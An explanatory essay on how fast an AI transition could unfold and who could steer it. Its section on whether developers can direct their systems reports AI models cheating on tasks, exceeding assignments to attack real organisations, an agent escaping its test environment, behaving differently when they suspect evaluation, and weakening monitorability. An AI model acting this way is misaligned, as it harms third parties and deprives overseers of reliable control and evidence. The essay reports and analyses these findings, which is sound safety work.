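Davidson assumes that capabilities improve continuously, so his model isn't evidence that they will. But it shows that AI could go from a fifth of cognitive work to all of it, without any jump in capabilities, in less time than the EU took to pass one law. The model leaves out delays in putting AI to use, which is partly why Davidson's own range is wider than the model's. He gives a 10 per cent chance that takeoff takes less than about four months and a 10 per cent chance that it takes more than 20 years.

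### The feedback loop in numbers

Davidson's estimates fall so much once AI joins in because of recursive self-improvement. A simple model shows when such a loop speeds up and when it slows down. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a given set of chips, and let *R* be all the research done so far. Suppose that

*A* = *R*^*r*.

The exponent *r* is the number of times that efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. (It differs from the number of further improvements that each improvement sets off, but 1 is again the critical value.) To double *A*, researchers have to multiply *R* by 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before. If AI does all the research and research effort rises in proportion to *A*, effort also doubles each time *A* does. The next doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*)/2,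 or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until efficiency is up 32-fold | Time until it is up about 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 59 months | 27 years |
| 1 | the same | 30 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 24 months | 3 years and 2 months |

At *r* = 1.2 the doublings take 6 months, then 5.3, then 4.8, and so on. The whole endless series adds up to 6/(1 − 0.891), or about 55 months, so the model reaches infinity in just over four and a half years. No real process does that, because something runs out first. Still, the curve is as smooth as anything Altman describes, and hardly anyone would call its last year manageable.

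Early progress gives little warning of an explosion. After one year, efficiency has risen 3.4-fold at *r* = 0.7, fourfold at *r* = 1 and 4.4-fold at *r* = 1.2. Measurements of software efficiency are so rough that researchers could easily confuse these cases, although the first leads to decades of gradual improvement and the last to an explosion.

Published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimate roughly 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and values above 1, with wide margins of error, for some other kinds of software. Estimates from past data are hard to interpret because researchers' computing power also grew over the same years, which makes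 it hard to separate what they achieved by thinking from what they achieved by running larger experiments.

The main objection to the model is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas. Suppose that thinking and experiments matter equally, so that doubling the thinking alone makes research go only 2^0.5, or 1.41, times as fast. If the stock of chips stays fixed, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 0.5) times as long as the last. At *r* = 1.2 that is 1.26 times as long, so progress slows instead of accelerating. The loop would accelerate at this value of *r* only if the exponent on thinking were above 1/1.2, or 0.83.

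Two developments could ease the limit that hardware places on AI research. More efficient software reduces the computing that many experiments need, so the same chips can run more of them. AI could also become better at choosing which experiments to run. *TastyBench* quotes the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, which predicted "sharply diminishing returns due to hardware and latency bottlenecks" unless that choice improved. Latency here means time spent waiting. If waiting for a training run takes up a tenth of a research project, even instant thinking can make the project only ten times as fast.

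Waiting takes up more of researchers' time outside computing. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) accept that mathematics and computer science would speed up much more than drug development or particle physics, which need slow or expensive experiments. They also expect growth in AI training to slow as it approaches limits on power, chips and data. They project a further ten-million-fold increase in effective computing over a decade, an average of fivefold a year, compared with more than tenfold a year before 2025. Their case for a very fast transition doesn't require growth to be unlimited, or even to accelerate.

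### How fast AI research was moving in 2026

Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts text after the first stage of its training, is the closest thing to a literal smooth curve. OpenAI published its record of this measure in November 2026, and Anthropic followed in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after that first stage. But loss doesn't depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A company with a smooth loss curve could therefore still be surprised by what its models can do.

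Measures of what models can do have risen faster and less regularly. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this length has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. Claude Opus 3, an Anthropic model, could do four-minute tasks in March 2024. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR put the later Claude Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours, close to the longest tasks it could measure. Once models can complete even the longest tasks in a test, it can no longer show whether their progress is speeding up. The tests also favour tasks with a clear right answer.

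METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, although a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. The main evidence is that an index combining many benchmark scores grew 1.9 times as fast as before. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

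These findings are hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The estimate also falls to 1.4 when the index includes models from all developers. Either Anthropic had understated its earlier progress or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Anthropic had told the public in August that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version of the same document. The two statements are compatible, but they give readers quite different impressions.

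Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's work as a sign that, on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. METR's figure of two can't settle that, because it is weak evidence about *r*. As AI takes over more of the research, total effort grows faster than AI efficiency does, so progress speeds up even if *r* is 0.7. That boost ends once AI does all of the research, and it would become clear only then whether the doublings keep getting shorter.

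In September, Anthropic also began to publish three measurements, one of which estimates the share of its AI research that its own model leads. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes the worry behind this measurement, which is that AI will go from collaborating with people to making the consequential decisions, such as the direction of the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* puts the share at 26 per cent in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

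This is a very steep rise, but Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and the share of work doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If the 26 per cent took no time and everything else went at its old pace, research would go only 1/(1 − 0.26), or 1.35, times as fast. Claude helps with much of the rest too, so the real gain may well be larger. Lines of code don't measure the gain any better. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that code output had risen eightfold while the real gain in productivity remained unclear.

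*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests the skill that the bottleneck argument depends on. The benchmark gives a model a fixed research problem and a budget of computing time. The model designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent runs them. The main score is how much less computing the model needs than a human expert to get equally far. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much as the best expert on each task, a multiplier of 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The leading models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

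This appears to be a sharp break in the trend, although in the same experiments the quality of the models' final results kept doubling every 14.6 months. Both findings can be right. Suppose an expert raises the score from 80 to 82 by doubling the computing budget. A model that scores 82 on the original budget then has a multiplier of two, although its result is barely better. The multiplier is the better guide to how quickly AI could drive further AI research, but the final result may better reflect what people outside the laboratory would notice.

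*TasteVal* has only eight tasks, and it doesn't test whether models can choose a problem worth working on. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) tested this in political science, using a leading scholar's published work for comparison. The newest models designed better studies than the scholar's but mostly failed to pick better questions. Such judgement is also difficult to score. When Anthropic built a test from researchers' preferences between proposals for AI safety experiments, it estimated that other researchers would agree with its answer key only 77 per cent of the time.

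Together, these measurements make it very likely that AI was speeding up AI research in at least one leading company by late 2026. They don't show that the process has become self-sustaining. They also come mostly from tasks that a computer or an expert can mark, so they may overstate how quickly AI is improving at other tasks.

### How a smooth cause has an abrupt effect

Even if AI improved smoothly by every measure, its effects could be abrupt. Many tasks consist of a long chain of steps, and one mistake ruins the result. An AI system that makes an error in 5 per cent of steps completes a hundred-step task less than 1 per cent of the time. At an error rate of 1 per cent it succeeds 37 per cent of the time, and at 0.1 per cent, 90 per cent of the time. An employer who tries the system every year as it improves finds it useless, then unreliable, then better than most staff. Falling prices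 can have a similar effect. Suppose AI can do an hour's work for $80 and the price halves every year. After one year the price is $40, still too high to replace a worker who costs $25 an hour. After two years it is $20, and every firm with such workers has a reason to switch at about the same time.

Cyberattacks have thresholds too. If breaking into a small company costs a thief $10,000 and yields $6,000, the thief soon gives up. If AI cuts the cost to $5,000, the same break-in becomes profitable, and so do break-ins at thousands of similar companies. Time also matters. Suppose that companies install a security fix two weeks after its release and attackers need a month to learn how to exploit the flaw, so the fix arrives first. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one week, the same companies are exposed for a week each time, even though they are no more careless than before.

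The most dangerous threshold may be military. Nuclear deterrence depends on enough weapons surviving a first strike to make retaliation certain. Suppose a country has 200 missiles, and a rival can find and destroy each one with a fixed probability. At 90 per cent, 20 missiles survive on average, and attacking would be reckless. At 99 per cent, two survive on average. At 99.9 per cent, there is an 82 per cent chance that none do. In practice, the missiles' chances of survival would not be independent and generals could not be sure of the figures, but steady technical progress could still remove the country's safety within a few years. Its leaders might also decide to strike before the rival reached that threshold.

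### Whether slow institutions are a danger or a brake

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, argues that AI is likely to compress a century of technological progress into a decade, and considers what would happen if it did. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. The paper estimates that the number of AI systems companies can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year, because the chips available for running them increase 2.5-fold and the efficiency of the software tenfold. If AI research effort were 1 per cent of human effort one year, it would be 25 per cent the next and more than six times human effort the year after.

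To show what this would feel like, they imagine the century from 1925 happening ten times faster. About 200 days pass between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that they would have taken a quite different and much riskier course if they'd had to decide within 24 hours.

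Rapid technical progress could do harm because human thought and official procedure would not speed up with it. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the twentieth century while awake for one hour and 40 minutes a day. They give the example of the first COVID vaccine approved in the United States. Officials were trying to hurry in an emergency, yet the Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting almost a month after the makers announced their trial results, possibly because it had to give at least 15 days' public notice. AI advisers could help governments decide faster, but some decisions will come before good advisers exist. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want governments to prepare early, for example by agreeing how to share power before anyone has too much of it. They don't claim that rapid progress would be worse than slow progress overall.

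Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also think that institutions change slowly, and they find this reassuring. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, whose effects arrived over decades. Inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to use it are separate steps, and the last is the slowest, especially where mistakes can do serious harm. Power stations were selling electricity in the 1880s, but American factories saw large gains in productivity only in the 1920s, after their owners had redesigned them around electric motors.

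Events since then have made the simplest form of that position harder to defend, and its defenders have restated it. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), describe AI as transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence, and they still think that people and organisations, more than the technology, will determine how soon the effects arrive. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and on open-ended ones, which fits the evidence from *TasteVal* and political science fairly well. They advise reforming institutions and making society more resilient, and MacAskill and Moorhouse would probably agree with most of this advice.

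The two sides disagree about whether the important effects need the cooperation of slow organisations. A hospital can't use an AI diagnosis until doctors, insurers and regulators accept it. A criminal who uses AI to break into the hospital's computers needs nobody's approval, and neither does an AI company that lets its own model run experiments. Anthropic's model went from leading almost none of the company's research to leading a quarter of it in six months, compared with the forty years that electricity took. So the slow spread of technology delays the benefits more reliably than it delays the harms. It is quite possible that medicine and schools will change at the pace that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect, while security and AI research change at the pace that MacAskill and Moorhouse fear.

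Kokotajlo offers a way to judge how manageable a takeoff is without looking at economic growth. He would call it slow to the extent that, before any point of no return, people can learn from smaller failures, many people are worried, several projects are about equally advanced, their AI systems differ from one another, and the world has already become visibly strange. By these standards 2026 looks encouraging. OpenAI paused after one of its agents escaped, which is how a developer should respond to a warning. Many people in the industry are openly worried, and no company has a commanding lead. But these conditions only give people an opportunity to act, and they could all hold until the moment opposition is neutralised, as in Kokotajlo's scenario.

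### Whether people adapt

Altman cites the industrial revolution as evidence that people can adapt, and over a century and a half it supports him. Britain's population roughly doubled between 1780 and 1840, most people found work, and their descendants became far richer than any earlier generation. People who lived through the first decades gained much less. Robert Allen (2009), in *Engels' Pause*, finds that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Between 1840 and 1900 wages grew faster than output per worker, by 123 per cent against 90 per cent. On these figures, most people who started work in 1780 died before wages rose substantially. Historians still argue about the dates, and Gregory Clark's wage series puts the gains earlier.

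Averages also hide what happened to the workers whose skills the machines replaced. In Bolton, handloom weavers earned more than 20 shillings a week around 1805 and about 6 in the early 1830s, and falling food prices made up for only part of the loss. Britain had about 240,000 handloom weavers in 1820 and about 43,000 in 1850. Many of them never moved to a better trade, and the occupation shrank largely because young people stopped entering it. Edmund Cartwright patented his first power loom in 1785, but Parliament did not pass a factory law with inspectors to enforce it until 1833. If AI shrinks many occupations in five years as much as the power loom shrank handloom weaving in fifty, a new generation will not have time to choose other work.

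A faster transition might shorten the bad years, because AI could raise output and create new kinds of work more quickly than steam did. But schools, trade unions and the right to vote also helped British workers claim a share of the gains, and nobody has found a way to make those develop ten times as fast.

Mowshowitz doubts that the comparison works at any speed. In his reply to Altman, he argues that people can adapt to some changes, but not to competing with something sufficiently more capable. After the industrial revolution, displaced workers moved to tasks that machines could not do. If AI is better at every task, it is also better at the new jobs people invent to replace old ones. He uses chess to question the hope that people will merge with their machines. After computers overtook the best players, a person and a computer together could still beat a computer alone for a while, but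 eventually the person no longer added anything.

He makes an exception for activities that count only if a human does them. People still watch humans play chess, for example, which is close to Altman's point that humans care about other humans. It is uncertain how many people could earn a living that way, or whether people could find paid work in areas where AI is better but too expensive or needed elsewhere. The latter depends on wages.

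The claim that people adapt is more convincing about their feelings than about their income. Altman is probably right that remarkable technology soon becomes routine, as chatbots did. Many retired people live well without a job, but they have a pension or savings, which workers displaced by AI may lack.

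## Who could steer the transition, and with what

Steering means deliberately changing the direction or results of technical change, as distinct from its speed. Anyone who wants to steer needs a goal, information about where events are heading, a means of changing course, and enough time to use it. Strength in one of these doesn't make up for the lack of another. Someone who clearly foresees a problem will still fail to avoid it if they can't change course or if they start too late.

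The comparison with a ship comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who later joined Anthropic. *Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, distinguishes rowing, which gets the ship to its present destination faster, from steering, which takes it to a better one. Advancing science and economic growth is rowing, and trying to limit climate change is steering. Karnofsky treats fairer relations among the passengers as a separate aim, which he calls equity. Altman's essay is mostly about rowing. He expects enough progress to make good policies affordable and leaves the choice of policies to others.

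Karnofsky admits that rowing has a better record than steering. Growth has improved most people's lives over the past two centuries, even if nobody fully understands why. The best-known attempt to steer whole societies towards a distant goal was Communism, and he knows of few cases, if any, where people foresaw a particular development more than 10 or 20 years ahead and successfully intervened. He still favours steering now, because he thinks people can see climate change and advanced AI coming more clearly than earlier generations could see their own futures.

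Steering a transition takes more than foresight, as the history of the ozone layer shows. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out, and production has since almost ceased. It helped that nearly everyone wanted to keep the ozone layer, that scientists could measure it, that only a few companies made the gases and they could develop substitutes, and that the damage was slow enough to allow thirteen years of argument. AI has no obvious substitute, and few people in the industry expect to have thirteen years to reach agreement.

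### Whether developers can direct their own systems

Developers are the obvious candidates to steer the transition because they decide what to build, but they first have to control their models. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, published tests of five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. It defined cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that was outside a task's scope or against its explicit rules. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports rates from 7.8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, in 475 runs per model. Two later OpenAI models cheated in 11.4 and 12.6 per cent of runs. With this many runs, chance could explain differences that small, so the figures show no clear improvement from one version to the next. When testers asked about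 the cheating afterwards, the models described it as wrong less than half the time.

Another AISI test that summer had more serious results. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its assignment in nine of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and it ran without the cyber safeguards on Anthropic's general-release models. The escape of OpenAI's agent in July was a comparable failure.

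Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found a problem that a developer may not be able to fix by making a model's instructions clearer. When they re-created AISI's test in simulation, Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. In its reasoning it often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. They found similar results in other developers' models.

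Models now often suspect that they are being tested, which makes good results hard to interpret. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Suppose a model suspects a test in 960 of 1,000 trial runs and behaves perfectly in all of them, but misbehaves in half of the other 40. The testers see 20 failures, a rate of 2 per cent. If the model almost never suspects a test in ordinary use, its failure rate there will be close to 50 per cent.

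Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse, because it has less reason to spare targets it thinks are imaginary. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated. Newer models don't always behave better. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra, an OpenAI model, overstepped its task more often than two of its predecessors.

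Results on ordinary work are more encouraging, at least for some developers. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by a security start-up, measures how often agents cheat to complete everyday tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, and two versions of Google's Gemini 4 in 8.0 and 18.6 per cent. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI* (2026) gives 4.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. This wide spread suggests that cheating depends heavily on how a company trains its models, so developers have more control over it than the worst figures imply. But even a rate of 0.8 per cent would mean 80,000 cases of cheating a day if agents completed ten million tasks daily.

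The most serious incidents appear to be very rare. After Claude models broke into outside systems during tests that mistakenly had internet access, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four. But in most of those transcripts the model probably had no opportunity to attack anyone, so AISI's nine failures in 43 runs are a better guide to what a model might do with an opportunity and no safeguards. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents. It happened in January, and the company found it only in August.

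Developers would like to look inside a model if its behaviour in tests is an unreliable guide. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network is computing, and Anthropic has one of the largest teams. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team would shift from trying to explain networks completely, which had proved difficult, to safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are improving, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on them, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

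Many companies also use a second AI system to read what an agent writes and does, and to block harmful actions. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let such a monitor catch an agent doing something undesirable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. A developer can change course by retraining a model or switching it off, but has poor information about what the model would do when it thinks nobody is watching.

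### The race between developers

With more time, developers could improve that information, but those who wait risk falling behind their rivals. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) argue in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that a race is likely to reduce spending on safety research, willingness to wait while engineers install and test controls, and the use of any control that takes up computing power or makes the product worse.

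The race can be a prisoner's dilemma for companies as it can for countries. Suppose that two companies compete for a prize worth 100. If both are careful, or both race, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, it wins 80 per cent of the time. Each company that races adds ten percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would cost both companies 100. Subtracting the expected cost of the disaster from the expected prize gives these payoffs:

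| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company is careful** | Company 50, rival 50 | Company 10, rival 70 |
| **Company races** | Company 70, rival 10 | Company 30, rival 30 |

Each company gets 20 more by racing than by taking care, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race, and each ends up with 30 instead of the 50 it would get if both took care. The chance of disaster is now 20 per cent. If a disaster would cost the public 5,000, the public's expected loss is 1,000, which neither company has to take into account.

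A penalty can solve a prisoner's dilemma that inspection alone can't. If offenders are always caught, a fine of more than 20 makes care the better choice, but if inspectors catch only half of them, the fine has to be above 40. Making companies pay for the damage can also work. Racing raises a company's expected prize by 30 and the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, so racing is no longer worthwhile once the company would bear more than 300 of a disaster's cost. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so liability works worst for the largest disasters.

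Openness helps only if companies disclose the right things. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) found in a formal model that a race can become more dangerous when teams know more about one another's capabilities. A team that learns it is slightly behind may neglect safety to catch up. Publishing the results of safety tests doesn't carry the same danger, unless the results also show how close a company is to the next breakthrough.

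Anthropic's recent history fits the game fairly well. The company had promised to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities, regardless of what competitors did. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Its new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

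Anthropic's argument places it in the right-hand column of the table, where care earns 10 and racing earns 30. The argument is reasonable if a careful company in the lead would make the outcome safer. But every company can believe that its own lead would be safer, and if they all act on that belief, they get the race that none of them wanted. A company that promised to pause if the others did would lose little if they refused, but companies would need some way to punish one that broke such a promise.

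The decision damaged Anthropic's reputation. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) describes a statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories object that the company warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They range from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

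Anthropic can fairly answer that it proposed a coordinated pause in June and delayed its next model in November. Neither fact refutes the criticism, since a company in this game would sincerely prefer that everyone be careful but would race anyway. The delay does show that a leading company can give up some weeks on its own, but nobody has tested whether it would give up the lead.

Bostrom and colleagues mention another option, which is to favour paths of development that give one actor a decisive lead, so that it could stabilise the world if cooperation failed. This would end the race, but it would also create the concentration of power that Altman wants to avoid and leave everyone else dependent on that actor's goals.

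### The powers that governments have

Governments can change the payoffs, and the European Union has already done so by law. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026), the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, that is €1.2 billion, which may well be less than a lead in the race is worth, though exclusion from the European market would do the company far more harm than the fine.

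The EU's powers are weaker over what a company does before it sells anything. A developer could train a model in Texas and use it only for its own research, and the loss of European customers would not stop it. The Commission may soon test how far the law extends. Reuters, relaying a Bloomberg report, wrote in December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts such testing outside the law's scope, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026).

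The United States, where most of the leading developers are, has no federal AI regulator. Federal officials have held back particular models with export controls, which exist to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands. California makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but its law doesn't let the state block a model.

*The strongest AI bills yet*, which Transformer published in December 2026, describes three proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

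- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

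The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the game calls for. Liability would raise the cost of a disaster to the company, and evaluators on the premises would make offenders easier to catch. They could also see models that the company uses internally, which a rule about releases might miss. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If the length of the tasks that AI models can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will have grown more than twentyfold before the evaluators arrive. (The bill to ban superintelligence is separate from all three.)

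Some companies have already agreed to outside inspection. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR access similar to that of employees. It described the arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators*, comparing the six to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays.

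METR's embedded assessors have access like that of bank examiners, but they lack the same authority. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, and the agency that employs them can order the bank to change its practices. METR can only publish what it finds, minus anything the company removes. Embedded assessors therefore give the public better information but don't give anyone a new way to change course.

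International supervision is further off. In November 2026, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. So far the compact is a plan for negotiations. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law.

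### Whose goal counts

Even a government with all the powers in these bills would need to know what to use them for. Altman wants AI systems to act towards "what we collectively really want", but people want different things and may have no collective preference.

Dividing money shows the difficulty very clearly. Suppose that three groups of equal size vote on how to share 100 units of wealth from AI. An equal split loses to a proposal that gives the first two groups 50 each, because both of them gain. A majority can also overturn that proposal, and the next ones:

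| Shares of groups 1, 2 and 3 | Proposal that beats it | Groups in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 50, 0 | 0, 60, 40 | 2 and 3 |
| 0, 60, 40 | 40, 0, 60 | 1 and 3 |
| 40, 0, 60 | 50, 50, 0 | 1 and 2 |

The last proposal in the table is the same as the first, so the voting can repeat the same cycle indefinitely. The outcome depends on when the voting stops, or on who decides which proposals come up for a vote.

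The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble extends beyond majority voting. Suppose a rule turns any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. If the rule puts A above B whenever everybody does, and its order for A and B depends only on how people rank those two, then one person's preferences must always prevail, whatever everyone else wants.

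A rule can escape Arrow's result by taking into account how strongly people feel. If a policy benefits two people by 1 each and harms a third by 5, a majority supports it, but the total is negative. Under such a rule, someone has to decide how to compare one person's loss with another's gain. Patrick Lin criticized the Asilomar principles for this kind of adding up.

If people disagree only about how fast AI should advance, and each prefers whatever speed is closer to their own ideal, the median voter's ideal speed will beat any other in a majority vote. There is no such middle position when people vote on how to divide money. A society may therefore find it easier to agree on the speed of the transition than on who should get the benefits, which is a problem for Altman's plan.

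The word "really" adds another problem, because it means AI should serve what people would want on reflection instead of what they choose. Mowshowitz points out that the social media feeds Altman complains about are well aligned with the companies that run them. He also asks whether a feed that served each user's true preferences would count as aligned if society wanted people to spend less time on it and make more friends. Someone has to decide how far AI should override users' choices in favor of what they would want on reflection or what society wants.

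Mowshowitz's larger objection is that Altman asks for things that conflict. If every AI system acts towards what people collectively want, it is hard to see how Altman can also give users "a lot of freedom". The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that this kind of conflict can arise even over small matters. In his example, a prude and a libertine have one copy of a scandalous novel. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the libertine read it. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each decides about his own reading, the prude refuses and the libertine reads the book, even though both would prefer that the prude read it. An AI system acting on that shared preference would have to push the prude to read a book he has the right to refuse.

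Altman would reply that society needs to agree only on "broad bounds", within which users can do as they like. Traffic law works this way, since it sets speed limits without telling drivers where to go. An AI system could likewise obey its user unless a request falls outside the bounds. This answers much of the objection, because people can agree that nobody should build a biological weapon even if they disagree about nearly everything else.

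Bostrom and colleagues offer a method for finding more such agreement. They ask how facts about a world with superintelligence should shift each existing view, rather than picking one set of values. For instance, some of these facts might be reasons to give economic equality more weight, however much someone gives it now, or to care about different kinds of inequality. The method is useful only if many views shift in similar directions. Almost every set of values gives a reason to avoid a catastrophe, so avoiding one easily meets this condition and requires much less agreement than steering towards a particular outcome.

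Bounds on individual requests still leave two gaps. Rules about tax and ownership are also bounds, and they bring back the problem of dividing 100 units among three groups. Individually harmless choices can also add up to a result that nobody chose. Each company might lawfully replace its staff and then its managers with AI, until people had little influence over the economy. A rule that judges one request at a time can't prevent that outcome. Mowshowitz calls it gradual disempowerment and asks how spreading power widely would prevent it.

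The remaining defence is that people can correct mistakes as they go. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI argues that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening, put regulation in place and work out collectively what they want. AISI's conduct in 2026 is a good small-scale example. After its test went wrong, it paused its riskiest evaluations, tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it resumed most of its evaluations about two months after disclosing the incident.

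AISI could do this because it noticed the mistake, had the authority to stop, and still had time to correct it. Society took much longer to respond to social media feeds, Altman's own example of misaligned AI. Facebook introduced its news feed in 2006, and no country barred children under 16 from social media accounts until Australia did in December 2025. By then the companies that ran the feeds were among the richest in the world and could afford to fight the law.

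## Whether cheap and widely available AI spreads the gains

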